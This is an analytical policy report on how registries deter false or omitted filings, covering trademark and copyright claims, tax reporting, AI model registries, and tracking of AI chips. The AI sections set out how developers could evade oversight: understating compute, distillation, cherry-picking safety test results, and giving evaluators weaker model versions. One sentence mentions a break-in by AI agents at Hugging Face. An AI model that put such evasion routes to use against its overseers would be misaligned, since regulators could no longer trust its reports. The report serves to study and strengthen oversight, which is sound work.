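In an invented example, half of the people harmed by a false claim notice it, one in ten of those contest it, and nine in ten of those win. The chance of defeating the claim is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5 percent. A tribunal that always ruled correctly would raise that chance only to 5 percent. Doubling the share of people who contest would instead raise it to 9 percent.

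The US trademark office (USPTO) usually handles a case well once it opens one, but outsiders rarely ask it to. Schwab and Tarcu (2025), in *Trademark ex parte expungement and reexamination proceedings*, count 608 outside petitions between December 2021 and May 2025. The office opened a case on about 60 percent of those it had considered, and it cancelled at least some goods or services in three-quarters of the finished cases. A petition therefore succeeds about 45 percent of the time. At $400 for each class of goods, the fees come to roughly $900 per success, not counting the work of gathering evidence, which takes more than a single internet search. Fear of reprisal probably doesn't deter outsiders, because they can file anonymously.

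*The Implementation and Effectiveness of Trademark Expungement and Reexamination Proceedings* (Leighton, 2025) reports more than 3.3 million active registrations. Even if only one in ten listed a good or service the owner did not sell, the petitions would have reached fewer than one in 500 of the faulty registrations. Over the same period, the office opened 2,598 cases on its own initiative, and every completed case removed at least one good or service.

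Unlike the musicians MediaMuv stole from, who seldom noticed its false claims, a company that receives a settlement demand has certainly noticed the patent, so n is 1. But a is low because reviews are expensive and the patent office now refuses many of them.

### Penalties that filers do not feel

The law sets a serious penalty for false takedown notices, but very few senders suffer it. YouTube has the reverse problem. It closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools, but a sender who can open another account loses little. Probable false claims still made up just over 6 percent of requests through its open form in 2025. The expected penalty, qF, stays small in both systems.

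The USPTO's mass terminations instead reduce the gain B, because the applicant loses the registration. Applicants who know about the terminations have less reason to use a dishonest filing firm. But the firm has usually collected its fees before the registration is terminated, so terminations may do more to remove false claims from the register than to deter the people responsible.

### Displacement, small filers and approved intermediaries

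The .cn case is the strongest evidence against judging a safeguard by one registry's figures, because spammers moved to .ru and sent as much spam as before. Liu and colleagues also report that much of the fall in new .cn spam names came before the registry announced its rules, and they suspect that some spammers knew in advance. The timing is therefore less reliable evidence of what drove the spammers away.

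Displacement cancels the benefit only if the new entry serves the filer as well as the old one. A .ru link works as well as a .cn link in a spam email. But a company registered abroad is probably a poorer substitute for a British one if the fraudster wants a British bank account. Strict checks in one country may therefore be more effective against company fraud than against spam.

Fees raise a different problem, because honest and dishonest claimants pay the same amount. ICANN largely avoided this with a free allowance for ordinary returns, although a few honest registrars still paid. Registrars requested 33 exemptions, covering nearly 94,000 names, and three registrars complained when registries refused to excuse returns caused by fraud. An allowance works when each false claim is worth little and the abuser needs thousands of them. It would not have stopped MediaMuv, which took about $470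 per song. A fee high enough to make MediaMuv's fraud unprofitable would have been too high for many of the musicians it robbed.

When only approved intermediaries can file, fraudsters have a reason to hire or deceive one. Four months after the USPTO began requiring foreign applicants to use American lawyers, all five witnesses at a Senate hearing agreed that the rule had probably helped only temporarily, because dishonest filers were already adapting (IPWatchdog, *Another Front in China's Economic War*, 2019). MediaMuv exploited the same weakness in YouTube's Content ID by making its false claims through AdRev, an approved intermediary.

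Intermediaries profit from false filings too, but they have more to lose than an anonymous filer, such as a law licence or access to Content ID, so a penalty could be large enough to deter them. I know of no study that has measured whether such penalties reduce false claims.

### When software writes the filing

The filing cost c consists of the registry's fee and the work of making a claim look right. Software now removes almost all of that work for many kinds of text and pictures. Automated claims are not necessarily worse, though. On YouTube in 2024, uploaders disputed 0.54 percent of claims detected by software and 1.13 percent of claims made by hand, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. But that software was searching for real copies, and the incentives are different for someone who uses software to invent evidence.

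Suppose faking one trademark specimen takes an hour of work worth $20, the filing fee is $250, and a registration is worth $260 to the filer. The filer would lose $10. If software makes the fake for a few cents, the filer gains almost $10. Raising the fee to $280 would make faking unprofitable again, but every honest applicant would also pay the extra $30.

Safeguards that examine only the document are likely to lose the most effectiveness. Schwab and Tarcu's signs of fraud include a product photograph that also appears under another brand, the same tracking number on several invoices, and addresses that don't exist. A picture generated from scratch has no original to find, and a program can easily vary the tracking numbers and use real addresses.

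They also recommend checking records that the filer does not control. A challenger can look up a drug in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of approved products, or a commodity trader in the National Futures Association's register. A more convincing fake does not change those records. For the same reason, identity checks should be harder to fool when they use a national login like Denmark's than when they rely on a photograph of a document. Random audits can still catch better fakes if the auditor tests something outside the file, for instance by trying to buy the product.

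Reviews that depend on expert hours are harder to sustain because the number of filings can grow faster than the number of examiners. Fees still deter false claims, however convincing the filing looks, as long as the false claim is worth less than the fee.

Software can also help people contest claims. YouTube forwarded only about a fifth of the counter-notices it received over removals in late 2023. It rejected the others mostly because they lacked a required detail or did not explain the uploader's right to the material. A program could fix both faults for honest uploaders, but also for dishonest ones.

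### When the temptation is silence

The comparison above changes a good deal in a duty registry, where filers are tempted to leave things out:

- A filing fee makes silence slightly more attractive.
- Restricting access makes no sense when the registry wants everyone to file.
- An identity check confirms who filed, but not what they left out.
- A challenge needs an entry to contest.
- Publication lets outsiders spot omissions, but it can also make reporting more costly for the filer.

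The expected penalty, qF, matters most, where q is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the penalty. If reporting a fact would cost a company $10,000 and the penalty for hiding it is $100,000, the company gains by hiding it unless the chance of punishment exceeds 10 percent. A registry that waits for complaints will rarely get near that, so it needs a source of information other than the filer.

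The best evidence that third-party reporting works comes from income tax. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the tax authority had picked at random for thorough audits. People concealed about 0.3 percent of the income that employers, banks and others also reported to the authority, and about 40 percent of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit raised self-reported income but had no effect on the rest, which people were already reporting almost in full.

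An employer's wage report raises q close to 1, because a computer can compare it with the tax return. In the example above, a penalty of little more than $10,000 would then be enough. But the employer has its own reason to report wages, because it can deduct them as a cost. A third party that gained from leaving the wages out would be a much weaker check.

Filers can also respond to a cross-check by falsifying an entry that nobody else reports. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) followed companies in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue was lower than other records implied. The companies declared more revenue, but they raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, so they paid very little more tax. A cross-check on one fact may therefore improve that entry without improving the registry as a whole.

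Audits can check facts that no third party reports, but their accuracy can depend on who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some plants were randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because these changes were made together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. This is still stronger evidence than most of what exists for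 benefit registries, because the researchers assigned the reform at random.

Whistleblowers can report things that cross-checks and audits are not set up to find. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees brought 17 percent to light, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The paper presents this as evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, although health care also differs from other industries in other ways. More than 80 percent of the named employees said they had been fired, pushed out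 or given significantly different duties.

Legal protection and rewards make each person more likely to report an omission, and when many people know about it, a small increase can greatly raise the chance that someone does. If 20 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. At 5 percent each, it is 64 percent. If only three people know, it is about 14 percent even at the higher rate. Colleagues influence each other, so the true figures could be well below these.

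## Registries of AI models

An AI model is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT. A registry of models is a duty registry, because registering brings the developer paperwork and scrutiny but little benefit. Developers are therefore more likely to leave out a model, or to understate its size or risks, than to register one that doesn't exist. No government runs exactly the registry that researchers have proposed, but several have rules that partly overlap with it.

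### What the proposals would collect

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They proposed national registries for models slightly more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence, without handing over the model itself. A deceptive filing would bring substantial penalties, at a minimum removal from the registry.

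Removal would hurt a developer because the proposal also makes it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. Customers would have to ask for proof of registration, so a developer could not easily sell a model while hiding it. This seems the strongest part of the design. It is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own use, which the ban also covers, because there is no customer to ask for proof. Hadfield and colleagues also expect that most of those who comply will mean no harm, and that registration will expose the people who evade it, but it would do so only if someone found the unregistered model by another route.

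McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out the details. Developers would register a model before deployment, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Here are the fields they recommend, with the ways an outsider might check each one:

| What the developer would report | How an outsider might check it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the developer, and whether the model is open-source | Public records |
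| Number of parameters, outline of the architecture | Inspect the model |
| Compute used in training, retraining and post-training, and the hardware | Chip and electricity records |
| Amount, type and origin of the training data | Mostly the developer's own files |
| Security standards | Inspect the premises and systems |
| Methods and results of the developer's tests | Repeat the tests |
| The model's functions and how the developer monitors it after release | Use the model, ask for the logs |

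Outsiders can easily check only the first row. McKernon and colleagues compare their registry with the American register of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, where inspectors visit to confirm the entries and officials run background checks on key staff. They advise against attaching licences or safety standards to an AI registry for now, because nobody yet knows which standards work, but they want fines set as a percentage of annual turnover.

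### What exists at the end of 2026

Most current rules depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators use it as a rough proxy for what a model can do. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that no model had reached when McKernon and colleagues wrote. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

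| Rule | Who files | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring, education and policing | National authorities, after the entry | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU notice for large models | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
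| China's algorithm filing | Providers whose services can sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration | About $14,000 and loss of the filing |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | A new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

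McKernon and colleagues describe the European database as mainly a contact directory. It is also late. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in June the Council approved amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025).

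Providers in China must file within ten days of launch, giving their name, the field of application and a self-assessment. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have also had to pass a security assessment, in which officials test the model's answers. This is probably the most thorough check in the table, but its main purpose is to control AI's effect on public opinion. It does little to show whether a company has described the model's size or dangers honestly.

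California requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The same law requires developers to report serious incidents. The idea came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

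The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will rest on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI seems right about the law as it stands. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice, says that SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but it also says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, which supports part of ARI's point.

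The penalties differ more than the table suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest report about a risky model would cost a company $5 million in bad publicity. If the most it can lose in California is $1 million, hiding the risk saves money even if the state is certain to find out. A company with $10 billion in sales could face a European fine of $300 million, so hiding the risk would save money only if the chance of punishment were below about 1.7 percent. This calculation leaves out repeated violations and the scandal that would follow discovery, which may worry a large company more than either fine.

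### The bills in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves evaluation to independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers but requires approval before a company can release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

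SB 53 resembles the American recording offices described at the start of this report, while the MONITOR Act would create something closer to a Spanish registrar, who examines a right before certifying it. Approval makes entries more reliable if the examiners are good. But it also gives companies more reason to file falsely, since a truthful filing could stop a product they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars building. A registry that can block models therefore needs much better verification than one that only collects information.

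### Providers who exempt themselves

The EU's high-risk list has an exception for systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents before a person reads them. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Under the original AI Act, a provider that exempts its system must write down its reasons and register the system anyway, with a short summary of those reasons.

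In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that registration because it thought systems posing little risk should not require paperwork. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep the requirement, and the May 2026 agreement did so.

There is a strong case for keeping the requirement that providers register their exemptions. If 2,000 providers register, an authority can examine the systems of a random 100 and estimate how many of the 2,000 exemptions were wrong. Without the list, it would have to find wrong exemptions through complaints, and people rejected by a hiring program rarely know which program it was. Registering takes an honest provider very little extra work, because it had to write down its reasons in any case.

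California has a similar gap. Each developer decides for itself whether a model crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If it decides the model did not, it files nothing and leaves no record of the decision. Short declarations from developers that came near the threshold would give the state records to sample.

### Strong models under the threshold

A developer can also stay off a register honestly if its models fall below the compute threshold. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Outside estimates had typically been too high.

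IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks better algorithms account for much of the recent progress, so a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models. He said this was why a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had escaped regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

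The disclosure does not show that every leading model falls below the threshold. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more. Even so, a register that lists the two or three largest models but omits others that advanced the frontier would give a government a poor picture of it.

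Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden small developers and help rich ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times more. Kaplan's statement, made four days later, weakens that comparison, since some frontier models evidently used less than a tenth of 10²⁷. But Sacks's concern about small developers has some basis, because a well-funded start-up can afford 10²⁵ operations. They cost about $14 million, assuming a chip that rents for $2 an hour, performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of its capacity. On the same assumptions, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million.

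California adds a revenue test, so that only developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heavier duties. This spares start-ups, but it also asks less of a small company that builds something dangerous. McKernon and colleagues would instead set separate thresholds for compute, model size and training data, and treat models for risky fields such as biotechnology with special caution. A developer would then have to stay below several thresholds at once to remain unlisted.

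Another option is to measure the model rather than the compute used to train it. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies agree on limits tied to pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means a better model. An evaluator with access to the model can measure its loss again, but can't remeasure compute used months ago. However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which developers train the model to solve problems and write code. A developer could also try to stay off a register by giving the evaluator a weaker version.

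A registration duty that starts at release also misses models that a company uses only internally. The charts Kaplan published include three such models from Anthropic, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The 2024 proposal requires registration before public deployment, so none of the three would have needed an entry yet. The 2023 proposal sets no such condition, so it would probably have covered them. The SAFE AI Act would cover such models too, because its tests come before internal use.

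### Understated compute and split models

Nobody has documented a false entry in an AI model registry, mainly because there have been few registries in which to make one. The opportunities are easy to find, though, and compute is the obvious place to start:

operations = chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used

A company that runs 50,000 chips for 60 days, at 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 percent of capacity, performs about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations and has to file in California. If it reports 35 percent of capacity, the total falls to 0.91 × 10²⁶ and it does not have to file. Sales and electricity records outside the company, which a later section discusses, give evidence of the number of chips, but the share of capacity is in the company's own logs, and a five-point difference could pass for an honest error.

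Outside estimates are not much help here because AI companies keep their compute figures secret to protect their competitive position. The public estimates for Claude were wrong by enough to put models on the wrong side of the threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it divides its compute between uses and that outside evaluators monitor the figures. That would make it harder to understate compute, at least for companies that volunteer.

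A developer can also train a large model that it never releases, then train a smaller one on the large model's answers, a technique called distillation. If the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one 3 × 10²⁵, the released model is well under California's threshold, although much of its ability came from a model above that threshold. The European Commission's guidelines partly close this gap by counting the compute used to generate training data.

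Developers could also avoid a new report through how they name a model. California requires one when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and the developer is the first to judge what is substantial. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable members. This would save a lot of paperwork, but a developer could then place a much stronger model in an old family and call it an update. Making the family's entry depend on tests of each member would probably fix this, though it raises the question of who runs the tests.

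### Choosing which results to report

Every sentence in a test report can be true and the report still mislead. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. A developer that runs it once has a 20 percent chance of a clean result. If it runs five versions of the test and reports only the cleanest, the chance rises to

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

This assumes that the five results are independent, which overstates the effect somewhat. The developer need not intend to deceive anyone, since researchers often adjust a test that gives a surprising result and leave alone one that gives the expected result.

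Medicine faced the same problem with drug trials, and one remedy was to have researchers register a trial before it starts, so that others can see when results are not reported. An AI registry could ask developers to list their planned tests before training ends. McKernon and colleagues propose no field that does quite this, although they ask for methods as well as results.

The more direct remedy is for someone else to run the tests, and here the companies have moved ahead of the law.

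### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

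These arrangements could expose most of the false entries described above, since an evaluator with an employee's access can read the compute logs and see which tests the company ran and dropped. But the public may learn much less than the evaluator does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

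The reason for the redactions is plausible, but a company would also give it if it wanted to hide something. METR had negotiated a sensible safeguard, the right to state whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they still have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows. METR writes that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which is when other experts' readings would be most useful.

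A government registry could solve this problem by letting evaluators file the full report in confidence and publish the redacted one. California already requires developers who redact their published documents to keep the originals for five years.

The other weakness is that AI companies choose their evaluators and can presumably decline to renew an agreement. ARI (2026) and other groups made a similar complaint in a letter to Senate leaders, writing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The Gujarat pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a reform that, among other changes, stopped the plants from choosing and paying them.

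Making audits compulsory would not by itself remove this weakness. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. If the developers choose and pay those auditors, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old one. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has the government do the testing itself.

### AI companies and the laws that cover them

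AI companies have an interest in these rules and are among the few organizations with the knowledge to write them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none. These are opinions about what might happen, and the study did not measure whether industry influence changed any particular law.

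The clearest case so far is a bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents sensible policies that Congress should act on. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than under existing law.

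Sacks attacked the same draft from the other side. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The two criticisms can both be correct, because a low compute threshold combined with a high bar for blocking a model would require paperwork from many companies while leaving the largest developers fairly free to release what they like. A theorist like Stigler would expect an established firm to favour that combination.

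But McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers. He believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its rivals and so has more of them between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, though he acknowledges that he cannot see the rivals' figures. If he is right, Anthropic would be unlikely to choose 10²⁵ in order to burden its competitors.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is not yet capture. Drafting a bill is good evidence that Anthropic intended to shape the law, but Congress has not passed the bill, and the proposals that followed are stricter. The Next Web reported that after safety advocates objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause that would override some state laws. The leak partly served the same purpose as publishing filings in other registries, because it let outsiders read the draft and object.

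People also move between the groups that design the rules and the companies that must follow them. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy for five years when she co-wrote the 2023 proposal. Cuéllar, another of its authors, collaborated on the 2024 report, helped write *Trust but Verify* and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, is now at OpenAI. All three works argue that companies should disclose more than was then required, so these ties are weak evidence that industry shaped their content. The risk of capture is greater when officials expect a job at a company whose filings they are checking.

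### Whether registration favours large companies

Sacks's other argument is a version of the problem with flat fees. A large laboratory can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up cannot. McKernon and colleagues share this concern and warn regulators not to overburden small organizations.

The burden depends on what the registry requires. If an entry costs $200,000 to prepare, an invented but fairly generous figure, it adds about 1.4 percent to the cost of a $14 million training run, and few start-ups would abandon a model over that. Mandatory outside testing, or waiting for approval while a rival sells its product, could cost far more. The argument that registration protects incumbents is therefore weak against a simple register but much stronger against a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's. A revenue test or a fast track for smaller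 models would matter more under such a system.

A ban on using unregistered models, as in the 2023 proposal, might hurt volunteers and university teams, who often publish models for anyone to download without a legal department or any sales to pay for one. They would need a registration threshold well above anything they could train, and their models would also need to stay below it after other people had trained them further.

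### Squatted names on model-sharing platforms

Platforms that host downloadable models are also registries. They are benefit registries, because a trusted name attracts users. Hugging Face hands out account names first come, first served, as domain registrars do. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that a stranger could register the name of a deleted account and put a harmful model at the old address. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed some models at such addresses, so their customers could have run the stranger's code. Retiring the names of deleted accounts would prevent this with almost no burden on honest users. Lookalike names are harder to stop, but a government register of models could help if each entry included a digital fingerprint of the genuine files.

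## Registries of chips and computing power

A developer can misstate how much computing power went into a model, but the chips it used are physical objects that someone made, sold and installed. A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is. A fuller version would also record who rents large amounts of computing power.

A chip registry would attract both omissions and false claims. Owners who want to train a model without reporting it would be tempted to leave chips out. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since 2022, so a buyer who plans to send them there has a reason to lie about who will use them.

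The United States has no such registry. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He said the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

### Counting chips from the factory

The most detailed proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), would track chips from the factory onward. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023, so monitors could count every chip that leaves the production line. Each company that handles a chip would be responsible for it until the next one takes it over. When the chip reaches its final owner, an international group of governments would record its serial number and the owner's name in a directory.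 Owners would have to report any chip they sold or damaged.

Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the directory and ask to see those chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. A matching number on the chip shows that the owner has not secretly resold it.

A chip registry can start from the factory's total and look for chips that are unaccounted for. Nobody could do this for songs or inventions. There was no complete list of the songs that MediaMuv might claim, for example. A chip can also be in only one place at a time, unlike a song or an invention.

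Advanced chips use a lot of electricity, which gives inspectors another check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an operator who claims its chips are idle can support the claim with the building's power draw, if inspectors also know about any generators on site. Ten thousand high-end chips draw roughly 10 megawatts. Electricity records could therefore expose an undeclared data centre, but 100 missing chips out of 10,000 would change the total by about 1 percent, too little to notice.

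### What a random check of 300 chips can find

Suppose a company has 10,000 registered chips and 1 percent of them, 100 chips, are missing. If inspectors pick chips at random, each pick has a 99 percent chance of landing on a chip that is there. The chance that 300 picks find at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Because inspectors would not pick the same chip twice, the exact figure is slightly higher, 95.3 percent.

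The number of chips to inspect depends mostly on the share that is missing, not on the size of the registry:

| Registered chips | Missing chips | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 (0.01%) | About 29,500 |

Random checks are therefore good at finding large diversions and poor at finding a few servers missing from a huge stock.

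The 95 percent figure holds only if the inspectors choose the chips, the owner cannot prepare for the visit, and an inspector always notices a missing chip. If the owner could pass off a fake half the time, the figure would fall to about 78 percent. The registry must also be complete, since inspectors cannot pick a chip that was never listed. A missing chip is only a lead, because chips fail and owners throw them away. An inspector would need to know how many losses are normal before treating a missing chip as evidence of smuggling.

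Shavit applies the same arithmetic to what the chips do. Software on each chip would save a record, at random moments, of the model it was training. The owner would keep the details of each training run, and inspectors would check that the chips' records match them. An owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need at least 314 of them to train a model with about 10²⁵ operations in a year. Inspectors would have to check 771 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of finding one that took part.

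Shavit estimates that runs of that size would require about 232,000 checks a year if there were 10 million chips worldwide and the chips were faster. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

This second part is much less certain. Shavit says that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect a forged training record, and that chips sold before the scheme began might be impossible to upgrade or even find. The proposal also depends on governments cooperating. The ownership directory needs none of the new software, so a government could start with that. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested a similar measure, requiring companies to notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. CNAS thought BIS could require this under its existing powers.

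### False buyers and fake servers

Several American prosecutions show what people declare when they divert chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Most of the details below are allegations.

In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people who ran a small company in California. The company had told its supplier that the customer for one $28.4 million order was in Singapore. An American export officer in Singapore could not confirm that the chips had ever arrived, and a single visit to the address given showed that the named customer did not exist there.

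In a Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors said a company with "Realtor" in its name had never sold any property and had used false contracts and paperwork to ship 400 Nvidia chips to China. Agents stopped two later shipments. A Houston businessman pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of chips with papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. Other suspects in the same investigation allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

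A New York case from March 2026 is the most worrying for inspection schemes. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold servers through a company in Southeast Asia that falsely claimed to be the final user. Before audits, the group allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers and moved serial-number labels onto them. An auditor who only counted servers and read labels would have found nothing wrong. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would read the number stored electronically inside the chip, which a dummy cannot supply.

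The largest inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore had opened an investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. American officials inspected the company in person with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

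Epoch AI, a research group, cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported from Nvidia. A registry could check for such gaps routinely by comparing the maker's sales records with a count of the chips on site. Prosecutors unsealed an indictment on December 8, 2026, about two years after officials first became suspicious. It accuses the head of a Chinese electronics company who worked with Megaspeed of conspiring to divert servers to China (CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026)).

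Setting up a shell company costs very little compared with a $28 million order, so the cost of a false claim hardly matters to a smuggler. Smugglers can also use shell companies to get around limits on small orders. Under a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May, buyers in many countries could each have ordered about 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, so ten shell companies could have obtained about 17,000.

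Checking buyers' identities would help, but smugglers could hire fronts like Britain's ghost directors. It would be more useful to check whether the buyer has a building with enough power for the chips, and whether the chips are still there six months later. AI Frontiers mentions a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, a buyer that should have prompted both checks.

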